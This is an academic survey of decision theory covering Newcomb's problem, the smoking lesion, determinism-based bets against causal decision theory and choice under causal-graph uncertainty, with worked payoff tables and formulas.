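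The graphs also show how to define the game with transparent boxes. If the predictor had to forecast the act, an agent could refute every forecast by taking one box only when the million was absent. The graph would then contain a cycle from the act to the forecast and back. The predictor can instead forecast what the agent would do if she saw a full box. That forecast depends on her rule rather than her act, so the graph has no cycle.

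### The effect of imposing a theory

Sjölander adds two variables to a structural causal model. One is the decision theory that a person follows, and the other, M, is her subjective model of the world, which may be wrong. U(a) is the utility that would result if an intervention set her act to a. In his definitions, a person whose subjective model is m chooses the act that maximizes:

- EDT: E(U | A = a; m)
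- CDT: E(U(a); m)

The "m" marks these as her estimates, not the true averages. Because the two are separate, we can ask how well a theory would work for people with mistaken beliefs, which we cannot do using definitions with a single probability function.

Sjölander also states a standard for comparing theories, by which the best theory is the one that would produce the highest average utility if an official made a whole population follow it, perhaps through education. He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT by this standard if people's models are correct and the theory they follow affects their utility only through their acts. In the smoking case, a population that followed CDT would smoke and have an average utility of −1, while one that followed EDT would abstain and average −11.

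Newcomb's problem breaks the second condition, because the predictor may respond to the theory itself. Let x be the small sum and z the large one. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast if the official imposed CDT instead of EDT. People who follow CDT gain x by taking the extra box but lose an average of zΔ through less favourable forecasts. CDT therefore does better only if

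Δ < x / z

With the usual prizes, the limit is $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001. If the 99% predictor were still as accurate after the change, Δ would be 0.98, and CDT would do worse by $980,000 − $1,000 = $979,000. If the predictor looked only at things the change did not affect, such as age and sex, Δ would be 0 and CDT would do better by $1,000.

This makes precise the claim that one-boxers end up richer, but it does not refute CDT. The official acts before the forecasts are made, so even by CDT's standard the official should impose EDT whenever Δ is above 0.001.

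Sjölander's CDT also differs from the theory that philosophers usually defend in that he takes its expected values to be averages over a population. He contrasts it with a new "personal decision theory", under which each person maximizes her own expected utility. Suppose 60% of people would be happy only if they smoked and 40% only if they did not, with happiness worth 1 and unhappiness 0. Under his version of CDT, everyone should smoke, which gives an average utility of 0.6. If people know which group they are in and follow personal decision theory, the average is 1.

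But Lewis's formula uses the agent's own credences about what her acts would bring about. If she knows that smoking would make her unhappy, the formula ranks abstaining higher, whatever the population average. If she knows only the population figures, the average is the best information she has. Sjölander suspects that some philosophers did mean the individual version, though he found no clear statement of it. His proof that personal decision theory is at least as good as CDT assumes that each person knows exactly what would happen to her under each act. The gain comes from this extra knowledge, so it is not evidence against CDT as Lewis or Joyce understood it.

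### A predictor that sorts people into categories

How large Δ would be depends on how the predictor works. Neal gives a detailed model of one that needs no simulation of anyone's thoughts. It sorts people by facts such as where they were born, whether they have taken a philosophy course, their height and the volume of their brain. For each category i, let wᵢ be its share of the population, qᵢ the proportion of its members who take one box, and pᵢ the probability with which the predictor forecasts one-boxing for them. The accuracy for one-boxers and for two-boxers is then:

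- R₁ = Σ pᵢqᵢwᵢ / Σ qᵢwᵢ
- R₂ = Σ (1 − pᵢ)(1 − qᵢ)wᵢ / Σ (1 − qᵢ)wᵢ

Suppose 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and 20% are in a category where 55% do. If the predictor always forecasts the more common choice in each category, it correctly predicts 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. It can make the two figures equal by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It then correctly predicts about 77% of each group. At that accuracy, EDT values one-boxing at about $770,000 and two-boxing at about $231,000, while CDT still favours two-boxing by $1,000.

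To estimate the qᵢ, the predictor's operators would have to convince a sample of people that they were already facing an accurate predictor, since answers to a hypothetical question might not match real choices. Neal admits that this would take guile. Shafir and Tversky (1992) did something similar on a small scale. They told 40 participants that a computer program had predicted their choices, and 65% took one box. No such program existed, but a simple rule based on the participants' earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these success rates are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people.

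EDT and CDT conflict only if nothing the agent knows about herself, apart from her choice, changes her estimate of the predictor's accuracy. She therefore must not know too much about the predictor's method. Suppose a philosophy student knows that the predictor asked only what subject she studies, and that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes. She can infer that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Her choice then tells her nothing more about the box, so EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both.

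Neal's predictor creates a difficulty for FDT because it bases its forecast on the agent's height and birthplace and does not compute her decision function. It relates to her choice much as the lesion relates to smoking. If she supposes that her function has a different output, her height and birthplace stay the same, and so does the forecast. FDT then appears to recommend two-boxing, even if the predictor is as accurate as one that models her reasoning.

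The answer could change if many people in the predictor's data decided by the same function as she does. If that function had given a different output, those people would have chosen differently, the values of qᵢ would have been different, and the predictor might have made a different forecast for her. To know which act FDT recommends, she would have to know how many of them reasoned as she does, and how closely their reasoning must match hers to count as the same function.

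## What to hold fixed if the world is deterministic, from 2013

To follow FDT, an agent has to suppose that a function returns something other than what it must return. An agent who follows CDT has a similar problem if the laws of nature are deterministic. Suppose she is going to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The laws and the state of the world in 1900 then entail that she will. Any possible world where she takes one box has different laws or a different past.

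CDT requires an agent to hold fixed whatever she does not influence, including the laws of nature and the past. But Schwarz (2014) points out in *Decision-making under determinism* that facts outside an agent's control can jointly entail what she does, so she cannot hold them all fixed and still vary her choice.

Lewis allowed the laws to be broken, since his closest worlds match ours until a small miracle just before the act. Jeremy Goodman and Cian Dorr later kept the laws fixed and allowed the past to differ instead. The choice between these approaches makes no difference in Newcomb's problem or the smoking case, provided that the changes to the past are too small to affect the forecast or the lesion. Arif Ahmed devised two bets in which the choice matters.

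### The bet on the past

In the first, from Ahmed (2010), *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie is certain that determinism is true. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, entails that she will now lower her hand. She bets $1 on P at ten to one if she raises her hand, and $10 on P at one to ten if she lowers it.

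| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $10 | −$1 |
| Lower hand | $1 | −$10 |

If Suzie lowers her hand, the past and the laws entailed that she would, so P is true and she wins $1. If she raises it, P is false and she loses $1. CDT nevertheless recommends raising it:

1. P concerns only the state of the world long ago, judged by the laws that actually hold.
2. On Lewis's ranking, the closest worlds in which she raises her hand and the closest in which she lowers it all match ours until shortly before she moves.
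3. P is therefore true in all of these worlds or in none of them, so it has the same probability, p, whichever act she supposes.
4. Raising is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and lowering is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10.

Raising comes out $9 better than lowering for every value of p. If p is 0.5, raising is worth $4.50 and lowering is worth −$4.50, although she knows that raising will cost her $1 and lowering will win her $1.

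The error comes from outcomes she is certain will not happen. If P is true, she could raise her hand only by a miracle. The distant past would still be one from which our laws lead to a lowered hand, so she would collect $10. Ahmed observes that raising her hand is in effect a ten-to-one bet that something will break the laws of nature in the next five minutes.

The bet has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, and many causalists take both boxes even then. Ahmed thinks his case is worse for them, for two reasons. The first is that everyone he tried it on, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred lowering the hand, including causalists, who denied that CDT recommends anything else. The second is that many sensible people believe in determinism, whereas hardly any believe in an infallible predictor. The poll was informal, but most philosophers who have since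 tried to repair CDT share the intuition. A few causalists accept bets of this kind. Sandgren and Williamson (2020) call them "die-hard" causalists in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*.

Ahmed also gives a version without determinism. Suppose the laws make some past state 20% likely given that Suzie raises her hand and 80% likely given that she lowers it. If the state obtained, raising pays $3 and lowering pays $1. If it did not, raising loses $1 and lowering loses $3. CDT again recommends raising, although on average people who raise their hands lose 20 cents and people who lower them gain 20 cents. This version adds little, because it is an ordinary Newcomb problem with an 80% predictor, and a two-boxer already ignores such averages.

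### The bet on the laws

Ahmed published the second case in *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013). In the version in Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021), a scientist is finishing a paper on whether a deterministic system of laws, L, governs the universe. She can endorse L or deny it, and she cares only about being right, which is worth 1 to her, with being wrong worth 0.

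Suppose her credence in L is 0.99, her credence that she will endorse L is 0.9, and neither L nor her endorsing it is evidence about the other. Suppose too that if L is false, it would be false whatever she wrote.

| | Credence | Would she be right if she endorsed L? | Would she be right if she denied L? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true, she endorses it | 0.891 | Yes | Yes |
| L is true, she denies it | 0.099 | No | No |
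| L is false, she endorses it | 0.009 | No | Yes |
| L is false, she denies it | 0.001 | No | Yes |

The surprising answers are in the top two rows. If L is true and she endorses it, then L and the past entail that she endorses it. So in any world with the same past where she denies L, L is false and her denial is correct. If L is true and she denies it, then for the same reason L would have been false if she had endorsed it.

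Endorsing is therefore worth 0.891 and denying is worth 0.901. The difference of 0.01 is her credence that L is false, so CDT recommends denying however strong her evidence for L, unless she is certain of L. If she is certain, the two options are worth the same and CDT permits either.

A miracle makes the proposition in the scientist's bet false, but it doesn't change whether the proposition in Suzie's bet is true, because that proposition mentions the actual laws.

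### Keeping the laws and changing the past

On Goodman and Dorr's view, the closest worlds obey our laws perfectly and differ from ours, perhaps only microscopically, throughout the past. This gives the intuitive verdict in both bets. The laws no longer depend on what the scientist writes, so endorsing L is worth 0.99 and denying it is worth 0.01. If Suzie raised her hand, the world in 10 million BC would have been in a state that led to her raising it, so raising it is worth −1 and lowering it is worth 1.

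The view implies that if you had dropped a cup this morning, the early universe would have been different. Dorr replies that this is less absurd than it sounds, because the differences would be in details people rarely care about, such as the exact arrangement of atoms.

Williamson and Sandgren answer with the case of a scientist who does care about them. She believes in determinism, is almost certain that the universe was once in a particular exact state, H, and must endorse or deny H. Suppose she endorses H and is right. On Dorr's view, if she had denied H, the past would have been different, so she would also have been right to deny it. The table for L applies again with H in place of L, and CDT at least permits her to bet against her own evidence.

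Kment (2023), in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, changes Suzie's bet in a similar way. The proposition is now that the state the universe *actually* had yesterday, together with whatever laws hold, entails that she will not raise her arm. On Dorr's view the laws stay the same whatever she does, and the phrase "actually had" fixes the state, so the proposition has the same probability under both acts. With Ahmed's payoffs, raising her arm is again $9 better. Dorr's counterfactuals therefore fail in cases that mirror those where Lewis's fail.

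### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, shows that no way of supposing an act, however subtle, can deliver both of two verdicts that causalists want.

Let D say that certain deterministic laws hold without exception, and suppose you think D more likely than not. Let H now say that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that you will raise your hand. You face one of two decisions, with the same credences in each:

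- In "Betting on the laws", raising your hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D. You care only about being right.
- In "Newcomb on the past", you get a large prize if H is true, whatever you do, and a small bonus for keeping your hand down.

It seems you should raise your hand in the first decision. In the second, H is already true or false and you cannot influence it, so by the argument for two-boxing, you should keep your hand down and take the bonus.

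Consider any theory that values an act by averaging over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities on the supposition of the act. EDT, Gibbard and Harper's formula, Lewis's formula and imaging all do this. Call the probabilities a to f. Two of them are zero because the combinations are impossible.

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing you raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
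| Supposing you keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

1. To recommend endorsing D, the theory must make D more probable if you raise your hand than not-D is if you keep it down. So a > d + f.
2. To recommend taking the bonus however small it is compared with the prize, the theory must not make H more probable if you raise your hand than if you keep it down. So a + b ≤ d.
3. Together these give a ≤ a + b ≤ d ≤ d + f < a, which is impossible.

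Elga also shows exactly when you can hold both the past and the laws fixed. If H has the same probability whichever act you suppose, then a + b = d. If D does too, then a and e both equal your credence in D. Each row must add up to 1, so d + e + f = 2a + b + f = 1, and a can be at most one half. So if you think D is more likely than not, you must let the probability of either H or D vary with the act you suppose.

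Elga leaves open whether to give up one of the verdicts or to give up theories of this form. People who agree with Ahmed about Suzie have already made part of the choice, because "Newcomb on the past" is a variant of her bet. Suzie would get a better payoff in each column by raising her hand. If the fact that the unknown facts about the universe were settled long ago gives her no reason to raise it, it is hard to see why it should give you a reason to keep yours down for the bonus.

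### Impossible worlds and excluded outcomes

Williamson and Sandgren offer two ways for causal decision theory to handle the bet on the laws. One is to admit *impossible worlds*, which contain contradictions or other impossibilities. If L and the past entail that the scientist endorses L, the closest world in which she denies L can then keep both L and the past, and contain one local impossibility. Since L is true in that world, she would be wrong to deny it, which is the correct verdict.

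Their other suggestion still uses possible worlds but reinterprets the bet. A scientist who asks whether L is true wants to know about *this* world, not the one that would have existed if she had written something else. Even if denying L would have taken a miracle, L would still be a law of the actual world, so she would lose the bet by denying it.

With either repair, endorsing L is worth 0.99 and denying it 0.01. Williamson and Sandgren argue that if the bet were instead about the laws of whatever world results from the agent's act, she would not face a genuine decision, because which act would win could depend on which act she performed.

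Neither repair helps Suzie. Her bet already refers to the actual laws, and raising her hand still pays $9 more whether P is true or false. For her bet, Sandgren and Williamson propose *Selective Causal Decision Theory*. The agent excludes any combination of an act and a dependency hypothesis that she knows would break the laws, and rescales her credences in the remaining hypotheses separately for each act:

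EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ | Rᴬ) × U(A & Kᵢ)

Here Rᴬ is the proposition that the true dependency hypothesis is one that leaves A possible. Raising her hand is possible only if P is false, so it is worth 1 × (−1) = −1. Lowering it is possible only if P is true, so it is worth 1 × 1 = 1.

In Newcomb's problem with the 99% predictor, even an agent who believes in determinism does not know which combinations of boxes and forecast the laws of nature forbid. She therefore excludes none of them, and two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more than one-boxing.

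The theory needs a rule for how sure an agent must be that an outcome would break the laws of nature before she excludes it. If she must be certain, a drop from certainty to 99% can reverse the theory's advice in a bet like Suzie's. Sandgren and Williamson defend such a jump as the difference between an impossible outcome and an unlikely one. They also consider a vague threshold, or requiring knowledge instead of certainty, and leave the question open. The jump is awkward for a theory meant for people whose belief in determinism is based on physics, since they will rarely be certain.

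### A mixture of CDT and EDT

Kment also keeps the past and the laws fixed and evaluates each act on the assumption that it is compatible with them. Let Det say that facts outside the agent's influence settle whether she does A, and let ◇A say that those facts leave A possible. He shows that, when all the terms are defined, his theory is equivalent to a mixture:

EU(A) = P(Det | ◇A) × (EDT's value for A, given Det) + P(not-Det | ◇A) × (CDT's value for A, given not-Det)

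Suzie is certain of determinism, so she uses EDT's values, −1 for raising and 1 for lowering. In the bet on the laws, the value of endorsing L is the probability that L is true given that endorsing it is possible, and the value of denying L is the probability that L is false given that denying it is possible. If the possibility of endorsing or denying L is no evidence about whether L is true, she should endorse L whenever she thinks it more likely than not.

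They can be evidence, as in Kment's example of three blackboards, of which exactly one carries a true message:

| Message | Credence |
|---|---|
| L is true, and you will deny it because L and the past entail that you will | 0.6 |
| L is true, and you will endorse it because L and the past entail that you will | 0.1 |
| L is false, the laws are indeterministic, and there is a 1/7 chance that you will endorse L | 0.3 |

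The top message rules out endorsing L, so endorsing is worth 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1/4. The middle message rules out denying L, so denying is worth 0.3 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 1/3. Kment concludes that you should deny L, even though you are 70% confident that L is true. Selective CDT gives the same figures if we treat the three messages as dependency hypotheses.

Kment finds this plausible on reflection, because you should ignore a possibility in which you cannot endorse L when you evaluate endorsing it. EDT favours endorsement, since 70% of people who endorsed L in this position would be right, compared with 30% of those who denied it. A causalist is used to ignoring such averages, but doing so here means asserting something she thinks is probably false when she cares only about the truth.

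The consequences for the running examples are larger. An agent who is certain that the past and the laws determine her choice must use EDT's values throughout. She therefore abstains from smoking and takes one box, even though the predictor is fallible.

Suppose an agent is unsure about determinism, the statistics are the same whether or not it is true, and P(Det | ◇A) is the same for both acts. Kment's mixture then gives the same averages of CDT and EDT as for an agent unsure whether she is intervening, so a 1% probability that her choice is determined is enough to favour one-boxing. Kment accepts one-boxing for a convinced determinist and rejects the usual dominance argument for taking both boxes. CDT's verdict in the smoking case is harder to give up, because whether physics is deterministic seems irrelevant to whether to enjoy a harmless habit.

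### Defending CDT without amending it

Ahmed (2013) argued that CDT could escape his counterexample only through a modification that entails *incompatibilism*, the view that free choice and determinism cannot both exist. In his 2016 review of Ahmed's book, James Joyce tries to avoid both the modification and the general conclusion. According to Sandgren and Williamson, he replies that Suzie has no genuine decision to make, because each state in her table already entails what she will do. Someone who deliberates with such a table is doing "an epistemic exercise, not an agential one".

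Most decisions pass this test even if determinism is true. When you decide whether to carry an umbrella, you can use the states "rain" and "no rain", neither of which determines whether you carry it. Suzie cannot use coarser states because her winnings depend on P.

Sandgren and Williamson object that it is odd for someone to stop having a choice merely because she cares about a particular proposition. They also give a case in which each state rules out only one of three acts:

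| | P (rules out A₁) | Q (rules out A₂) | R (rules out A₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A₂ | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A₃ | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Whichever state is true, the agent has two acts to choose from, so Joyce's reason for withholding advice does not apply. If she is confident enough of P, ordinary CDT recommends A₁ because of the 100, which she can never get. Selective CDT values A₁ at 0 and the other acts at 10. Even someone who accepts Joyce's test must answer this case, though he may be right that Suzie's case is too strange to settle much.

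Two papers from 2024 respond to Elga's proof, which assumes that the agent supposes acts in the same way, with the same probabilities, in both decisions. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2024) denies that the agent must do so. Fusco's argument treats the laws as predictors and uses the fact that an agent's credences change as she becomes inclined towards an act. Since the two decisions have different payoffs, the agent may be inclined towards a different act in each, and so evaluate her options with different credences. This reply to the proof does not by itself solve Suzie's problem. If Suzie holds the past fixed, raising her hand is $9 better at every value of p, so no shift in her credences will change the recommendation.

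McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, develops another possibility that Elga had mentioned, which is to let the context determine how an agent supposes an act. She could hold the laws fixed when she bets on the laws, and the past fixed in "Newcomb on the past". Elga worries that this approach needs a rule for how the decision selects the supposition, and that one decision might combine the two cases. For example, raising your hand might both endorse D and forfeit the bonus, with a large prize also depending on H. Any such rule must also handle Suzie's bet, where holding the past fixed would recommend the losing bet.

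### Adding the past or the laws to a causal graph

The graphs for Newcomb's problem and the smoking case include neither the laws of nature nor the complete state of the world at an earlier time. Intervening on the act is much like allowing one of Lewis's miracles, and backtracking is much like changing the past on Dorr's view. But the equation linking a lesion to smoking is not a fundamental law, and someone who replaces it need not say how the underlying physics would have been different.

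This omission is harmless in the two running examples. The agent cares about money, pleasure and cancer, and once the graph includes the forecast or the lesion, none of these depends on further details of the past or the laws. But the payoffs of Ahmed's bets depend on exactly the details that the graph omits.

For Suzie's bet, we can add P as a variable:

- P → hand → payoff
- P → payoff

The intervention do(raise) removes the arrow from P to her hand and leaves the probability of P at p. Raising then has an expected value of 11p − 1 and lowering has 11p − 10, so the graph leads to the same losing bet as Lewis's miracles.

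We could reverse the arrow between P and her hand, which would give the values −1 and 1, but the graph would then imply that she influences the state of the world in 10 million BC. Ahmed considers a defence of this kind based on Peter Menzies and Huw Price's theory that causes are essentially means of control. He replies that every human action would then cause all the past events that determined it, and he doubts that such a theory is still about causation.

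A causal graph handles the bet on the laws better. If the graph has an arrow from L to the payoff but none between L and the act, intervening on the act leaves the probability of L at 0.99, so endorsing L has an expected payoff of 0.99 and denying it 0.01. Williamson and Sandgren suggest building causal models this way, starting from the constraint that the laws are independent of the act. The graph gives the intuitive answer because it leaves out how L and the past together determine what the scientist writes.

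The difficulty returns if the model also includes the past. Let one variable represent whether L is true and another whether L and the past entail that she will endorse L. Neither is an effect of her act, so do(deny) leaves both unchanged. The truncated factorisation then gives positive probability to a world where L is true, L and the past entail that she endorses L, and she denies it. By Elga's second result, no probability function over possible worlds can hold both variables fixed if she thinks L more likely than not. The calculation gives an answer only because it treats every combination of the variables' values as possible, although their definitions rule some out.

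To keep such a graph, she could interpret the extra combinations as impossible worlds, which doesn't solve Suzie's bet, or exclude them and rescale, as in Selective CDT. She could instead use Stern's account of intervention, on which P rules out an intervention just as a perfect predictor does. Suzie should then use conditional probabilities and lower her hand.

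## Choosing when the causal structure is uncertain, from 2016

In most of the cases so far, the agent knew which causal graph to use. But a smoker in the 1950s might have known the cancer statistics without knowing whether tobacco or a lesion caused the cancer. Such an agent needs a rule for choosing when she doesn't know which graph is right.

### Averaging over graphs

One natural rule treats each graph, together with its probabilities, as one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses. The agent works out what an act would be worth in each graph if she intervened to perform it. She then averages the results, weighting each by her credence in the graph:

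EU(a) = Σᵢ P(Gᵢ) × EU(do(a), Gᵢ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Paul Weirich (2015) for an explanation of this rule. In the smoking case, the two graphs give these values:

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking causes cancer | −10 | −2 |
| A lesion causes both | −1 | −11 |

If q is her credence that smoking causes cancer, smoking is worth −1 − 9q and abstaining is worth −11 + 9q. Smoking is better if q is below 5/9. The threshold is above one half because she would lose more by wrongly abstaining (10) than by wrongly smoking (8).

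An agent who follows EDT and considers herself typical of the population does not need this rule. Both graphs imply that 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers get cancer, so she values smoking at −10 and abstaining at −2 whichever graph is correct.

Ignoring the graph can also make EDT more favourable to smoking than CDT is. In a case from Stern, smoking raises everyone's risk of cancer, but a gene that makes people smoke also protects them, and the two effects cancel in the overall statistics. Here are some figures that fit his description:

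| | Share who smoke | Cancer rate if they smoke | Cancer rate if they abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of people have the gene | 80% | 14% | 2% |
| Half do not | 20% | 34% | 22% |

Overall, 18% of smokers and 18% of non-smokers get cancer, so under EDT smoking is worth −8 and abstaining −18. But if the agent intervenes, her chance of having the gene stays at one half. Her risk of cancer is then 24% if she smokes and 12% if she abstains, so under CDT smoking is worth −14 and abstaining −12. EDT therefore recommends smoking and CDT recommends abstaining, the reverse of what they usually recommend.

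### When the choice is evidence about the graph

Under the averaging rule, a graph's weight does not depend on which act the agent is evaluating. But her choice may be evidence about which graph is right. Suppose tobacco companies know whether smoking is harmful, and advertise more if it is, to replace the customers they lose. The agent knows that advertisements influence her without her noticing. She thinks she has a 40% chance of smoking if smoking causes cancer and a 10% chance if a lesion does.

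If her credence in each graph is 0.5, her credence that she will smoke is 0.25. Her credence that smoking causes cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes (0.5 × 0.4 / 0.25) and 0.4 given that she abstains (0.5 × 0.6 / 0.75). We assume that the lesion, if there is one, does not influence her own choice, so each act keeps the values in the first table.

| Credence that smoking causes cancer | Smoke | Abstain |
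|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both acts | −5.5 | −6.5 |
| 0.8 given smoking, 0.4 given abstaining | −8.2 | −7.4 |

A causal decision theorist who uses the agent's present credences recommends smoking, because the agent's choice cannot change whether tobacco is harmful. An evidential decision theorist uses the agent's conditional credences and recommends abstaining, because people in the agent's position who smoke do worse on average than those who abstain.

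In Newcomb's problem, the causalist can answer that every one-boxer would have done better by taking both boxes. That answer does not work here, because people who smoke would on average have done better by abstaining (−3.8 instead of −8.2), and people who abstain would have done better by smoking (−4.6 instead of −7.4).

So neither act is *ratifiable*. An act is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility once the agent supposes she has decided on it. If she decides to smoke, her credence that smoking causes cancer rises to 0.8, above the threshold of 5/9, so abstaining looks better. If she decides to abstain, it falls to 0.4, and smoking looks better.

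Jeffrey introduced ratifiability as an addition to EDT and used it to recommend two-boxing, the only ratifiable act in Newcomb's problem. Weirich and Harper later combined it with CDT's formula. In their versions, the agent supposes that she performs the act, not merely that she decides to, because she might fail to carry out her decision.

Causal decision theorists disagree about what to do when no act is ratifiable. Frank Arntzenius and Joyce argue that the agent should deliberate as in Death in Damascus, updating her credences until the two acts look equally good. If the conditional credences stay fixed, this happens when her credence that she will smoke is 7/18. Her credence that smoking causes cancer is then 5/9, and each act is worth −6.

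She may regret whichever act she then performs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against the act's rationality and Joyce thinks it does not. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation should end in a choice rather than a probability for each act.

Gallow and David Barnett instead measure *how far* each act is from being ratifiable. For each act, they suppose that the agent will perform it and subtract the alternative's value from the act's value. Smoking scores −8.2 − (−3.8) = −4.4 and abstaining −7.4 − (−4.6) = −2.8, so she should abstain. The method also gives the popular verdict against pressing the button that kills all psychopaths, since pressing it scores −100 and leaving it alone scores about −4.5. Jack Spencer objects that the method sometimes forbids an act that the agent will in fact perform, even when, given that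 she will perform it, the act has better prospects than any other.

Tossing a coin helps someone trying to avoid Death in Damascus, but it doesn't help the smoker. If using the coin is no evidence about which causal graph is correct, her credence that smoking causes cancer stays at 0.5. Smoking is then worth −5.5 and the coin toss −6, so tossing the coin is not ratifiable either.

As in the psychopath button case, any theory should let the agent update her beliefs if she notices which option she is inclined to choose. The two sides still disagree about whether she should also consider evidence that she would get only by acting.

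### Stern's interventionist decision theory

Stern developed a theory for agents who are unsure of the causal structure in his 2016 dissertation, and published it in 2017 as *Interventionist Decision Theory*. His rule is:

U(a) = Σ C(K) × V(do(A=a), K)

C(K) is the agent's credence in a causal hypothesis K, and V is the value of intervening to do a if K is true. Each K pairs a graph with a distribution of objective chances that satisfies the causal Markov condition for that graph. If the agent is considering two graphs and two distributions for each, she averages over four hypotheses.

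Stern wanted to answer Joyce's objection that Lewis's dependency hypotheses are maximally specific, so nobody can keep them in mind, let alone assign them probabilities. Lewis had suggested using counterfactuals to represent groups of these hypotheses. Stern shares Ellery Eells's complaint that this gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Someone in the lesion case should smoke because she cannot change her genes, not because a particular theory of counterfactuals is correct, and most people have no opinion about such theories.

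A graph requires less detail. The agent can consider only the variables that matter to her decision, as long as she includes every common cause of any two of them. A graph with an arrow from the lesion to cancer is compatible with the lesion causing cancer through diet or by some other route, so it represents many graphs that are more detailed, and she does not need to choose among them.

An agent may be certain that a lesion is responsible but unsure how common it is or how strongly it affects people. Smoking is better under every such hypothesis, so by Stern's rule she should smoke no matter how she divides her credence among them.

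The probabilities in each hypothesis have to be chances, because an agent who is unsure of the chances can have credences that violate the causal Markov condition.

This raises a problem if the chances include the chance of her own act. An agent who knew she had a 45% chance of smoking might seem to have nothing left to decide. Stern answers that the 45% can be the chance that she smokes if she makes no decision. A habitual smoker can sensibly ask how likely she is to smoke at the bar tonight if she doesn't make up her mind. If the graph also has a variable for her decision, Stern would let a hypothesis contain a set of chance distributions, so that it doesn't have to assign her decision a definite chance.

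The distinction gives her a third option of letting her usual habits decide. For a typical person in the smoking case, this option is worth 0.5 × 10 − 11 = −6 under both graphs, because half the population smokes and 11% get cancer. At a credence of 5/9 all three options are worth −6, and at any other credence either smoking or abstaining is better than leaving it to habit.

An act might also influence which causal hypothesis is true. Lewis could rule this out because his hypotheses described every influence an act might have, but Stern's are less complete. Stern replies that each hypothesis includes the effects of intervening. If this is not enough, one can require the hypotheses to include any influence of the act on the causal structure, without making them maximally specific.

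### Stern's argument against Pearl's formula

Pearl's formula weights each outcome by its probability under an intervention. Stern objects that this probability is defined only relative to a causal model, so Pearl's formula is no easier to use than Stern's. He also argues that someone who knows the graph but not the chances can make the wrong choice by following Pearl's formula.

To illustrate Stern's figures, suppose a football fan is deciding whether to wear a lucky scarf. She knows the scarf has no effect on the match, but she is unsure of the chances and has a credence of 0.5 in each of two hypotheses about them. Under both hypotheses, the scarf and the match are independent.

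| | Team wins, scarf | Team wins, no scarf | Team loses, scarf | Team loses, no scarf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Second hypothesis | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Her credence | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Her credence that the team wins is 0.5, but her credence that it wins given that she wears the scarf is 0.28 / 0.5 = 0.56. Both events have a higher chance under the second hypothesis, so one is evidence for the other without influencing it, as with tosses of a coin that may be biased.

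Suppose a win is worth 100 to her and wearing the scarf costs 1. If she conditions on her choice, wearing the scarf is worth 56 − 1 = 55 and going without it is worth 44. Under Stern's rule, wearing it is worth 0.5 × (40 − 1) + 0.5 × (60 − 1) = 49 and going without it is worth 50, so she should leave it at home.

Pearl could reply that the agent is not making a genuine decision if her credences link her choice to things it cannot influence. Stern answers that the agent is certain that her choice is an intervention and that nothing in the model determines it, so she has every reason to think the decision is hers.

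The argument is sound against conditioning on an intervention, but Pearl's formula does not require such conditioning. The fan could calculate the probability of a win under do(scarf) separately for each hypothesis and average the results using her present credences. The probability is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5 with or without the scarf, and Pearl's formula gives Stern's answer. As long as the utilities of the outcomes do not depend on the hypothesis, averaging the probabilities first gives the same result as averaging the values afterwards.

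Stern's rule also recommends smoking in the advertising case, since it uses the unconditional credence of 0.5. He argues that someone with causalist convictions should use the rule, but he does not claim to have shown that smoking in this case is rational. He attributes the rule's causalist verdicts to its assumption that every choice is an intervention, which he drops in the next chapter.

### Averaging compared with choosing the likeliest graph

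Researchers who infer a causal graph from data often select the most probable one and then treat it as certain. Kaptein (2025), in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, compares this method with averaging across the possible graphs.

His main example is a government deciding whether to expand a job training programme. People who have had training are more likely to find work, but perhaps only because people with better prospects sign up. Suppose expansion would cost 30, the benefits would be 100 if training helps, and the government's credence that it helps is 0.4. If the government relies only on the more probable graph, on which training doesn't help, it will reject the expansion. If it averages over both graphs, the expected net benefit is 0.4 × 100 − 30 = 10, so it should expand the programme.

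Kaptein concludes that averaging is worthwhile if there is substantial uncertainty about the graph, the graphs imply substantially different effects, and the agent's losses are sensitive to those effects. The first condition needs qualifying when the agent chooses between two acts. In the smoking case, the methods disagree only if the agent's credence that smoking causes cancer is between 1/2 and 5/9, and averaging then improves her expected utility by at most 1.

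If cancer were ten times as bad, at −1,000, averaging would recommend smoking only at credences below 1/18. At a credence of 0.1, an agent who selected the likelier graph would smoke, with an expected utility of −109, although abstaining would give her −101. Averaging can therefore matter even when she is fairly sure of the graph, if one mistake would be much worse than the other.

Kaptein also states a lower bound on how much averaging reduces the expected loss:

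κ × Δ × min(P(G₁), P(G₂)) × P(selecting the wrong graph)

Δ is the distance between the best acts under the two graphs, and κ measures how strongly the loss depends on the act. The formula cannot be right as a general bound. With the original utilities and a credence of 0.4 that smoking causes cancer, both methods recommend smoking, so averaging gains nothing, but the formula gives a positive number. It is more useful as a list of factors that tend to matter.

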